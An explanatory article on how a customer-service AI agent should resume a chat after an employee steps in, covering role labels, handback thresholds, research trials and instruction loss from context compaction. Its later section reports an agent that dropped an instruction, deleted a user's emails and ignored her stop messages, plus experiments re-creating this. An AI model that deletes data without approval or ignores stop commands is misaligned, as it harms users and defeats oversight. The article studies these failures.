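# How an AI agent should resume a conversation after a human has intervened

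## What happens when a person steps into an AI agent's conversation and then leaves?

A conversational AI agent is a program that talks with people in text or speech and can act for them, such as by looking up an order or issuing a refund. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write the next message in a conversation. Many businesses use these agents to answer customers and have employees available to step in when the agent handles a case badly or is not authorized to settle it. The employee may answer in the agent's place, correct what it wrote, or make a decision. When the employee is done, the agent may have to continue the same conversation.

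The user is the person the agent serves, and the operator is the business that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. The intervener is the person who steps in, usually an employee of the operator but sometimes the user, as when the user refuses an action the agent proposes. An escalation is the event that brings the intervener in. A user can cause one by asking for a human, and an employee, the agent or a monitoring program can also cause one. For example, Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes software that monitors AI agents' conversations and escalates them to human supervisors. The handback is the return of control from the intervener to the agent.

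An intervention differs from an emergency stop because the system is meant to resume afterwards. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a driver who halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed, after which the car continues parking. Herrmann adds that the change in the system's behaviour is temporary, but its effect on the case at hand may last. His examples come from cars, warehouses and heating systems, but the distinction also applies to conversation. If an employee joins a chat for five minutes and makes a promise, that promise still stands after she leaves.

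### What the agent reads before it writes

A language model does not remember a conversation between replies. Each time the agent has to write, the operator's software sends the model a transcript of the conversation so far, along with the operator's instructions and the results of any lookups. The model works from that text and from what it learned in training. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the software sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes requests to its models in the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the operator doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI charges for it as input each time a new response continues a stored chain of responses.

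Each message in the transcript carries a role label that identifies its source to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defines five labels: "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for those from whoever built the application, "user" for what the end user writes, "assistant" for what the model writes, and "tool" for the output of a program such as an order lookup. The labels also determine whose instructions prevail. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Text under "assistant" or "tool" has no authority to instruct the model, though the model can still use it as information.

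After an employee intervenes in a conversation, the agent and the user may have seen different messages. None of the five labels is for an employee who talks to the user. The application assigns the labels, and OpenAI and Anthropic both allow it to label text as "assistant" even if the model didn't write it. An employee's messages may therefore reach the model under the model's own label or another one. If the chat software doesn't copy them into the transcript, they won't reach the model at all. In a very long conversation, they may also be lost later, because software such as ChatGPT cuts the history when it exceeds what the model can process. The user typically sees only the messages meant for her and may not know that private instructions exist.

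### Four kinds of intervention

Herrmann ranks interventions by how much mental effort each requires of the person who intervenes. For an agent that has to resume the conversation, what the intervention leaves in the record matters more. Interventions sorted this way fall into four kinds: a takeover, an answer written or edited behind the scenes, private guidance to the agent, and the approval or refusal of a proposed action. Practitioners have drawn up similar lists. The trade commentary *Forget about handoffs. The future is jazz* separates "authorise", "prompt", "intervene" and "takeover". *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording the joint work of people and agents, has separate entries for approval, override, "whisper" and handoff.

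In a takeover, the intervener replaces the agent and speaks or acts directly. Cresta, which sells software for contact centres, lets a supervisor halt the agent, talk with the customer for several turns and then hand back. If the software has copied the whole exchange to the agent, the agent will see dialogue it took no part in, which may include promises or decisions that the user may now rely on. The intervener may also have changed something outside the chat, such as an amount in the billing system, and the agent will learn of the change only from a note or by looking it up.

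When a person writes or edits an answer behind the scenes, the user doesn't notice. Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* describes supervisors who address the customer through the AI agent, so the customer takes a person's words for the agent's. The transcript may not show that a person stepped in either. Shahid and colleagues point out that some systems save only the final text of a human edit, without the change or the reason for it. Their protocol would store the difference between the draft and the final version, along with the reviewer's rationale. An agent that receives only the corrected text has no sign that anyone found its draft wrong, so it may repeat the error later in the conversation.

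Guidance is an instruction from the intervener about how the agent should act from then on. The agent stays in the conversation and must follow the instruction while talking to a user who has not seen it. *HILA™ workflow*, a product page from the vendor ASAPP, presents this as an alternative to transferring the customer, with the agent consulting an expert and then continuing by itself. Guidance can be simple to implement. For example, Anthropic lets the operator's software insert a system message partway through a conversation, directly after a user message, with the same authority as the instructions given at the start.

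The last kind is the approval or refusal of a proposed action. The agent proposes, say, a refund, and the software pauses until a person decides. LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, documents four possible decisions, and they leave different traces:

- After an approval the action runs and its ordinary result comes back. Nothing in that result marks it as reviewed.
- After an edit the action runs with altered details. In one of the two operating modes the software by default also puts a note before the result, telling the model that a human reviewer replaced the call.
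- After a rejection the action does not run. The software writes a message where the result would have stood, and the reviewer can add feedback.
- A "respond" decision is for questions that the agent puts to a person. The person's reply comes back as the result of a successful action.

LangChain warns developers against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the refusal would count as a success. It also warns that heavy edits to an action may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the same action several times. An agent can misread these records even though they are far tidier than a human chat.

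### The late washing machine

Maya has bought a washing machine from an online shop, and the delivery is late. She writes to the shop's AI agent and gives her order number. The agent tells her that the shop cannot refund the 30 euro delivery fee. Dana, an employee, takes over the conversation, waives the fee "as an exception" and promises delivery on Thursday before noon. She then leaves the agent a private note telling it not to offer vouchers, and hands the conversation back to it. Maya writes, "So what happens now?"

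Dana's intervention combines a takeover with guidance, which current products allow. In *Enhanced human-in-the-loop with handoffs to AI Agents*, Dorman (2025) announced that employees using the service platform Kustomer could assign a conversation back to an AI agent and leave notes for it to act on. The vendor's announcement shows that the feature exists but doesn't measure how well agents use it.

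Suppose the agent now replies:

> I'm sorry that your washing machine is late. Unfortunately, we cannot refund the 30 euro delivery fee. Could you give me your order number so I can look into this?

The reply is courteous and would have been passable as a first message. But as a message sent after Dana stepped in, it has several faults, and fixing one would not fix the others.

That sentence takes back the waiver, and two different failures could have produced it. The software may have left Dana's messages out of the transcript, so the agent couldn't have known about the waiver. Or the model may have had her messages and still applied the general fee rule from its instructions. Better record-keeping would fix only the first failure. In the second, the model failed to infer from "as an exception" that Maya does not owe the fee and that the rule still holds for other customers.

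The agent makes Maya start over by asking for an order number she has already given. There is now a delivery to arrange or confirm, and a fee to take off a bill if Dana has not done so herself. The reply also fails to answer Maya's question, because it leaves out "Thursday before noon", which is most of what she wants to hear.

Maya also cannot tell who is writing. If she thinks Dana is still there, she will conclude that Dana has changed her mind about the money, which is worse than learning that a machine missed something. The reply complies with the private note by not offering a voucher, but an agent that never received the note could have written the same reply.

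The case would be harder if the delivery schedule showed no van for Thursday. The agent would then have a good reason to depart from what Dana said, and would need to decide whether to tell Maya, ask Dana, or do both. The reply above contradicts Dana without such a reason and without admitting it. The handback may also be partly at fault, if Dana left before anyone had told Maya the next step.

### Why research has looked the other way

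Researchers have mostly studied the handoff from the AI to the human, and the commercial reasons are clear. A chatbot that keeps going after it has failed may lose the customer, and one that gives up too soon uses paid staff time. Both losses occur at the handoff and are fairly easy to measure.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, treated when to hand a conversation to a person as a prediction task. They collected 7,500 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, and five experts labelled every message as "normal" or "transferable". A message counted as transferable if, for example, the customer asked for a human, received an unsatisfactory answer or showed negative emotion. Repetition by either side could also count. By this standard, a person should have stepped in at least once in 6,971 of the dialogues.

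Liu and colleagues built a model that flags when a conversation should be transferred to staff, based on each message's difficulty, emotional tone and similarity to earlier messages. On the dialogues about clothing, it reached an F1 score of 67.2, against 61.8 for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of correct transfer points that the model flagged. Because F1 counts a transfer one message too early as an error, they also devised a more lenient measure. In a dialogue with a single correct transfer point, a prediction that misses it by *d* messages scores exp(−*d*²/(2*T*²)), where *T* is the tolerance. With *T* = 1, a transfer one message early scores 0.61. Another setting adjusts the balance between early transfers, which reduce customer frustration, and late ones, which reduce staff workload.

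This line of work offers little guidance on the handback because its labelled dialogues contain only what the customer and chatbot wrote. Nobody could have learned from them how a chatbot should continue after a human agent has spoken. Follow-up work extended the same prediction. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) added customer satisfaction, and *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (2022) added labour cost.

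Studies of hybrid services, in which an AI and employees answer the same user through one interface, have had similar aims. In *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022) had a bot try once to answer each question and pass it to an employee if it failed. In a small test with 20 recruits, one employee with bots could serve 18 clients, most of them simulated, and they waited about as long for a human as 11 clients did without bots. The system saved the employee's answers in a database for later questions. The bot handled each question by searching for a similar one, so it never had to continue from what the employee had just said.

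Later work has kept the emphasis on handoffs from the AI to a human. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) lists a complete summary of the conversation, written for the human who receives the case, among its principles for a good handoff. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass the history or a summary to the human. Some vendors now sell products that can return the conversation to the AI, yet *Forget about handoffs* still says that handing a customer back is usually impossible. Liu and colleagues had already proposed, at the end of their paper, to study the "reverse-handoff" from human to machine, for cases in which the chatbot "has confidence to handle it".

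## When should the conversation go back to the AI?

Sometimes the employee who intervened should finish the conversation. If Dana has answered all of Maya's questions and taken the fee off the bill, the agent has nothing left to do, and bringing it back would only create a risk that it contradicts her. If work remains, whether to hand the conversation back depends on why the employee stepped in and what she left unfinished.

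### Reasons to decline a handback

Before taking the conversation back, the agent should check whether the cause of the escalation is gone. Suppose Dana stepped in because the agent had no authority to waive a fee. Once she has waived it, the agent can answer questions about the delivery as well as before. But if she stepped in because the agent kept misreading the delivery schedule, it will probably do so again after she leaves. If nobody recorded her reason, the agent has to infer it.

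The agent should also check whether a commitment still needs a person to fulfill it. Dana promised delivery on Thursday before noon. If nobody has booked that slot with the carrier and only an employee can, the agent can't keep the promise. Dana could still hand back the conversation and book the slot herself, provided the agent knows that it isn't booked yet and doesn't tell Maya it is.

It also matters whether the user asked for a human. If Maya wrote that she wanted to speak to a person, she may not have meant five minutes with Dana followed by the agent. The agent could ask whether she is happy to continue with it. If she isn't, the conversation should stay with the staff.

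An agent can decline only if the software lets it. In the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues, one participant proposes a handoff and another accepts it. The proposal lists the status of the work, the next action, and any blockers and constraints. An agent can also record an abstention when it should not decide a matter, so staff can tell a deliberate refusal from a timeout or a crash. In Herrmann's account, the automation takes over again after a set time or a certain event. The event could be one of the checks above, such as the carrier confirming the slot, but a timer would restart the agent without any check.

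### Alibaba's experiment with supervised chats

In the largest experiment on employees stepping into an AI agent's chats, no chat went back to the AI, but the results show which chats a person could rescue. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on its shopping platform Taobao, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it. Nobody used the agent in the first two weeks of August. From August 15 to 31, the 302 supervising workers oversaw it on standardized issues that the company considered suitable for AI, and handled their other chats themselves. Only 5.8% of all chats were about such issues.

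One monitoring program looked for frustration in the customer's messages, and another looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Either could escalate the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted. Workers who took over a chat finished it themselves, so the trial is relevant to whether a chat should go back to the AI but doesn't test what happens after it does.

Among the suitable chats, the treated workers' chats were about 15% shorter than the control group's, and their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of the day, they found a significant increase of 2.5 percentage points in this share, so the agent may have left some issues unresolved.

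To compare kinds of escalation, the study matched 11,069 agent-started chats to chats that control workers had handled alone. It matched them on topic, customer, worker, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

| Course of the chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
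| Software escalated an emotional problem | 954 | 50% longer | up 6.0 points | down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |

The paper reads its logarithmic coefficients for duration directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% for emotional escalations. The table converts them properly.

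After a technical escalation, the workers brought the chat up to the quality of one handled entirely by a person, though it took longer. They did not manage this after an emotional escalation. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the software escalating emotional problems late in the chat, when frustration had already built up. The workers also seem to have tried less hard after emotional escalations, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. In scores produced by a language model, they were less active in asking questions and offering solutions, though about equally empathetic. Alibaba paid the workers for these chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to their other chats, so they had little financial reason to persist with an angry customer.

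The comparison between kinds of escalation is weaker evidence than the trial as a whole. Alibaba randomized the workers but couldn't randomize which customers became frustrated. Matching on the first message does not solve this, since the frustration often came later. Some customers in the comparison group would have stayed calm with any agent, so part of the 0.93-point difference may reflect harder cases rather than workers failing to repair the conversation.

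Still, the results suggest different defaults for technical and emotional escalations. Once a worker has solved a technical problem, a handback has a reasonable chance of going well. After an emotional escalation, it would return the customer to the agent that had upset her. Compared with customers whom a person had served, customers in chats without any escalation came back about as often but rated their chats 0.86 points lower, even though those chats had gone smoothly enough for nobody to step in. Users may therefore dislike a handback even if the agent does the remaining work correctly. The agent dates from 2024, and customers may be more content with a current one.

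### When users take control themselves

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset, CowCorpus, in which people handed control back to the AI. Twenty participants each completed 20 web tasks with an AI agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. They could pause the agent, carry out some steps themselves and let it resume, so the person intervening was also the user.

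Guo and colleagues define the handback rate as the share of a user's interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. If a user intervenes ten times and the agent continues after seven of those interventions, the rate is 0.7.

Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by this handback rate and by how often, how much and how late they intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to keep control. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, earlier interventions and consistently gave control back. "Hands-off" users left the agent alone. The researchers describe the handback rates of the first three groups as low, medium and high, but give no numbers. The rate is undefined for the hands-off group because its data contain no interventions.

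A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust the agent. If someone steps in to click the final button, that intervention scores zero because the task is over. The rate also doesn't measure whether the agent did well after it resumed.

The participants gave three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- The agent had made an error or was stuck in a loop.
- Its actions conflicted with a preference, which the user had often not stated in full.
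- It could not cope with part of a website, such as a drop-down menu or a captcha (a test meant to keep out automated programs).

Guo and colleagues do not report how often users hand back control for each reason they intervene, but some problems are easier to resolve than others. Once the user has solved a captcha, the agent can usually carry on. If the user gets the agent out of a loop on one page, it may get stuck again on the next. After a conflict over preferences, handing back control makes sense only if the agent now knows what the user wants.

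### A stricter threshold for return

Robot learning researchers have exact rules for returning control to a robot that is learning a task from a human supervisor who sometimes takes over. In SafeDAgger, an earlier method, a program predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set threshold. If so, the supervisor takes over until the predicted difference falls below that threshold. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

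*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two thresholds instead. The robot calls the supervisor when the predicted difference between its action and hers exceeds the first threshold. While she acts, the program measures the actual difference, and the robot resumes only when this falls below a second, lower threshold. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat has the same kind of gap if it starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21.

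Suppose a program scores each of Maya's messages from 0 to 1 for the risk that the agent will answer it badly. With one threshold, a person answers whenever the score is at least 0.50. With two thresholds, a person takes over when the score reaches 0.50, and the agent returns only when the score falls below 0.30.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
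| One threshold | AI | person | AI | person | AI | person | AI | AI |
| Two thresholds | AI | person | person | person | person | person | person | AI |

The single threshold causes six switches, even though the scores barely change between messages 2 and 6. The two thresholds cause only two switches, but the person has to answer six messages instead of three. Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden as *B* = *L* × *C* + *D*, where *C* is the number of switches, *D* is the number of actions she performs, and *L* is the time one switch takes, counted in actions. If a switch takes as long as three replies, the burden is 6 × 3 + 3 = 21 with the single threshold and 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 with the two thresholds. The single threshold gives a lower burden only if a switch takes less than three quarters of the time of a reply. A switch will almost always take longer than that, because the employee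 has to read the chat before she can answer. The formula also omits the effect on Maya, who would be talking to a different speaker at almost every message.

Hoque and colleagues tested both methods ten times each on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53 switches, and LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21. In five of SafeDAgger's eight failures, the robot ran out of permitted actions, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to interventions that ended too early. However, the test does not isolate the effect of the gap between the thresholds, because LazyDAgger also used a measured difference instead of a predicted one to decide when to return control.

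Later methods use separate criteria for calling the human and returning control. ThriftyDAgger, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), calls the human when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. It returns control when the robot and the human agree on the action and the estimated risk is below a second threshold. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) adapts the criterion for calling to the robot's progress, so the robot stops asking for help in situations it has mastered. The paper reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency, in simulated driving and grid-world tasks.

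A comparable rule for conversation might have the agent draft a reply to each message while Dana is in charge, without sending it, and compare the draft with what she wrote. This would be harder than with a robot, because the similarity of two replies' wording doesn't show whether they agree on the fee. The draft may also match only because the agent has just read Dana's previous answer.

### Returning early or late

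Returning the conversation to the AI early frees staff for other customers, and the Alibaba trial suggests that this has some benefit. The treated workers switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. A later return takes more staff time but lowers the risk that the AI fails the same user twice.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, turn this trade-off into a rule. In simplified form, control returns to the machine when

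*J*(machine) + *s* ≤ *J*(person),

where *J* is the expected cost from then on under each controller and *s* is the cost of switching for both sides. The machine cannot resume by itself, because in their model the return needs the agreement of both.

Suppose, using invented figures, that finishing Maya's chat would take 4 euros of Dana's time, while writing a handback note costs 1 euro and running the agent costs 20 cents. Handing the chat back then saves 2.80 euros, before counting the risk of a second failure. If that failure would cost the shop 20 euros in staff time and lost goodwill, a handback is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is at most 14%. If Maya was already furious and the failure would cost 50 euros, the limit falls to 5.6%.

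Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone with a simulated human. Its average total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human was always in control and 45.6 when the machine was. A rule with a single threshold, based on the drone's distance from its target state, had the highest cost, 55.3. They attribute this to unnecessary switches, but they counted only 0.92 switches per run for that rule and 1.8 for their own. The single-threshold rule seems to have switched at the wrong times, which a second threshold would not necessarily fix.

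A related case suggests that the agent can build on what a more capable party has done. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model began programming tasks and a weaker one finished them. In one pair of models, the weaker solved 54.6% of the tasks alone, the stronger 75.8%, and the two in sequence 65.6%. In another pair, the figures were 63.6%, 85.8% and 81.0%. The sequence thus kept between half and four fifths of the stronger model's advantage, and less when the weaker model received the edited code without the record of the earlier work. These results are averages over switches in roughly the first half of the task, so they don't identify the best moment to switch, and the tasks didn't involve a customer who might lose patience while waiting.

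In customer service, it seems right to return the conversation to the AI early when the human has removed a specific technical obstacle and the rest is routine. If the user was angry or has already seen the AI fail at the same thing, the human should stay longer, often until the end.

### When to ask for the person again

After a handback, the agent should ask for a person again if the original problem recurs, if a commitment turns out to need someone with more authority, or if the user asks for a human. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds more general triggers: the agent is making no progress, is too uncertain about the facts, or has reached the limit of what it can do. The agent should save the state of the work so that nobody has to start over, and its request should state the original goal, what it has tried, why it is asking and what it suggests. If someone has already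 intervened, the request should also include what they decided. That person is the obvious one to ask again, if available, because they will have less to read.

The agent should not wait until the user is angry. In the Alibaba trial, workers who stepped in unprompted did so earlier than the software's emotional alarm, and ratings fell less. But the right moment is hard to predict. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained on CowCorpus found only 22% of the steps at which users intervened, and half of its alarms were wrong. Sixteen participants still rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier version, though participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions. An operator could use predictions to decide when to ask the user or an employee a question, but a user's explicit request for a person should count regardless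 of what the model predicts.

Since a second failure does more harm than the first, the agent should also call for help at a lower level of risk than before. If the operator lowers only that threshold, the gap between it and the return threshold shrinks, and rapid switching becomes likely again. In the example with Maya's messages, calling at 0.35 would leave a gap of just 0.05, so the return threshold would have to fall to about 0.15. Few conversations would get that low after two escalations, so it is simpler to let the second intervener finish the conversation.

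## How does the agent find out what was said, and by whom?

When Maya writes "So what happens now?", the agent knows about Dana's intervention only from what the shop's software has added to the transcript or what the agent can look up. No standard role label fits an employee, so the developer has to choose where to put Dana's messages, and that choice affects how the model interprets them.

### Three ways to store Dana's messages

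The table shows the labels under three possible arrangements. It leaves out Dana's private note about vouchers, which the software could send as an instruction under all three.

| Entry in the transcript | Dana under the agent's label | Dana under the user's label | Dana as a named speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya reports the delay and gives her order number | user | user | user |
| The agent refuses to refund the delivery fee | assistant | assistant | assistant |
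| Note that Dana, an employee, has joined | absent | absent | system |
| Dana waives the fee "as an exception" | assistant | user | Dana, employee |
| Dana promises delivery on Thursday before noon | assistant | user | Dana, employee |
| Note that Dana has left | absent | absent | system |
| Maya asks what happens now | user | user | user |

If Dana's messages carry the agent's label, the model reads a conversation in which it refused to refund the fee and then waived it. It will probably treat the promises as its own to keep, which is what the shop wants. But nothing in the transcript explains the change of mind, and the shop's instructions still rule out refunds. The model may conclude that the waiver was its mistake and apologise to Maya, or that it is allowed to waive fees and offer to drop another charge later in the chat. The interface can make this worse, because Anthropic combines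 consecutive messages with the same label into a single turn. The refusal and the waiver would then become one message that contradicts itself.

When Dana's messages appear under the user's label, the model will probably think Maya wrote them. It would then read Dana's promise to waive the fee as Maya's own claim that her fee is waived. A careful agent doesn't grant refunds on a customer's word, so the more closely it follows the labels, the more likely it is to apply the rule, refuse the refund and break Dana's promise.

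If Dana appears as a named speaker, the model can tell that someone else made the promises, that they came after the refusal, and that she has left. Her name alone isn't enough, since "Dana" could be Maya's sister, so the note has to include that she works for the shop and is allowed to waive fees. Noting her departure also matters, because an agent that assumes Dana is still there may leave Maya's question for her to answer.

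These are predictions from how the labels work, and an operator should test them on its own model before relying on them.

### Formats for a third speaker

Some interfaces let software attach a name to a message. User messages in OpenAI's Chat Completions interface have an optional name field. LangChain has a similar field, meant to prevent confusion about who said what when several agents work together, and passes the name to model providers that support it. But a developer complains in *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the company's newer interface has dropped the field.

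A name also doesn't change a message's rank. Under OpenAI's published rules, a user message with the name "Dana" would still rank below the shop's instructions, so the rule against refunds would override her exception.

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a guide for developers, offers a way around this. If a system message added partway through a conversation conflicts with earlier instructions, the later message takes precedence. For Maya's chat, such a message could look like this:

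```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": "Dana, an employee who may waive fees, answered the customer in this chat from 14:02 to 14:07 and has left. She wrote: 'I am waiving the 30 euro delivery fee as an exception. Your washing machine will arrive on Thursday before noon.' The customer has seen this. In a note the customer has not seen, Dana asked that no vouchers be offered."
}
```

The message quotes Dana, so the software can leave her words out of the other turns, which keeps them from merging with the agent's or Maya's. The wording follows the guide's advice to state facts and let the model act on them. Claude models resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so "ignore what the customer says about the fee" would be less effective.

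A system message normally has to follow a user message directly, so a separate note of Dana's arrival can't go between the refusal and the waiver, where Maya wrote nothing. A single note after Maya's question has to cover both Dana's arrival and her departure. Anthropic warns that two of its models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, may ignore a system message placed right after the result of a lookup. Because system messages carry the operator's authority, the guide tells developers to keep third-party content out of them, which would include any email from the carrier that Dana pasted in.

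### How models react to words they did not write

Storing an employee's words under the agent's label doesn't guarantee that the model will process them like its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how models continue text they wrote and text they didn't. Their measure was entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives each possible token *v* a probability *p*(*v*), then

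*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, about what it would be if six tokens were equally likely.

Web text differs from chat in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also had five models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all the answers under the assistant label. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In further tests, the difference was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with about 70 billion. Llama showed no such difference before it was trained as an assistant. Overall, they report that a model's entropy on its own text is a third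 to a quarter of its level on other text.

Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise *S* of a token is −log of the probability that the model had given it. When G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text, the entropy of the next prediction changed by roughly

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*,

where *a* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. On text that the model generates itself, *S* equals *H* on average, so the first term averages zero. Another writer's wording tends to be more surprising, which pushes entropy up. In the chat format *β* was strongly negative, so entropy fell unless a token was clearly more surprising than expected. The link is causal, since entropy also rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for surprise.

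One of their experiments resembles Dana's intervention more closely. They asked a model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the question itself was about haggis, and the same happened with all eight topics they tried. Dana's waiver also changes the direction of the conversation, so labeling it as the agent's message might make the following replies more variable.

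The experiments do not show whether a model would keep Dana's promise, because they compared a model's text with that of other models, not a human colleague's, and used simple prompts and models well behind the best available. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes drift back to their own view when someone else has written an earlier turn in their name. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by style as well as by label. So it seems safer to say in plain words who Dana is than to rely on a label.

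### Messages that never reach the agent

The chat may not record everything an intervener does. If Dana phones Maya, the transcript shows only a gap between two messages. The agent can look for traces elsewhere. If the billing system shows that someone took 30 euros off the bill at 14:06, the agent can infer a waiver, though not that Dana called it an exception. A spoken promise of delivery on Thursday leaves no trace until somebody books the slot, so an empty schedule isn't evidence that Dana promised nothing.

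The operator may also hide part of a takeover on purpose. If Maya gives Dana her card number, the shop has good reason to keep it from the model. The record can still show that Dana took payment details and that the software withheld them. Without that entry, the agent may ask Maya for her card number again. Similarly, a user may take control of an agent's browser to type a password. The agent doesn't need the password, but it needs to know that someone else has used the page so that it rechecks the page before acting.

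Sometimes the agent can see what has changed but not who changed it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the design program Figma and had ten professional designers work with it. The agent compared the canvas before and after each round of its work but did not separate the designers' edits from its own. It sometimes misread or reverted their edits, and the designers this happened to stopped intervening while it worked.

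Son and colleagues then built a second version that kept separate summaries of the user's actions and the agent's. It also checked what the user had changed while the agent was inactive, and revised its plan only if those edits conflicted with the plan or pointed in a new direction. Twelve designers used this version and worked alongside the agent in about a third of their 255 requests. The two studies had different tasks and were not a controlled comparison, so they don't show how many reversals the separate summaries prevented. Maya's agent could make the same error. If it found her bill 30 euros too low and the log didn't mention Dana, it might add the 30 euros back.

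### Instructions lost in a summary

Even if the software records Dana's instruction correctly, the agent may lose it later. When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can process, many agents replace the older part with a model-written summary. Developers call this compaction. Maya's chat is far too short to need it, but an agent that works on one case for hours may compact its conversation many times.

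Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such a loss in February 2026, in an account that Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting emails and ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, so she rushed to the computer it was running on.

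The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case and attributes the explanation to Yue. She was not entirely sure of it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but may have missed something.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation 100 times with a different model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when it received a message to continue that didn't approve any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 runs. It did so in 28 of the 75 runs in which the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the total from 30 to 13. Compaction can therefore cause the failure Yue described,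 though the experiment doesn't establish what happened in her inbox. The 2 runs in which the summary kept the instruction show that an agent may also break an instruction it still has.

Dana's request not to offer vouchers is the sort of instruction that summaries lose most often. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. They used a language model to extract 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction and to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what not to do or touch.

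Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need a prohibition for that. An agent can also recover much about what it is building from files it has written, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In Maya's case, the agent could look up the waiver in the billing system if someone had entered it there, but it had nowhere to look up the voucher instruction.

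Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary builds on the previous one. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

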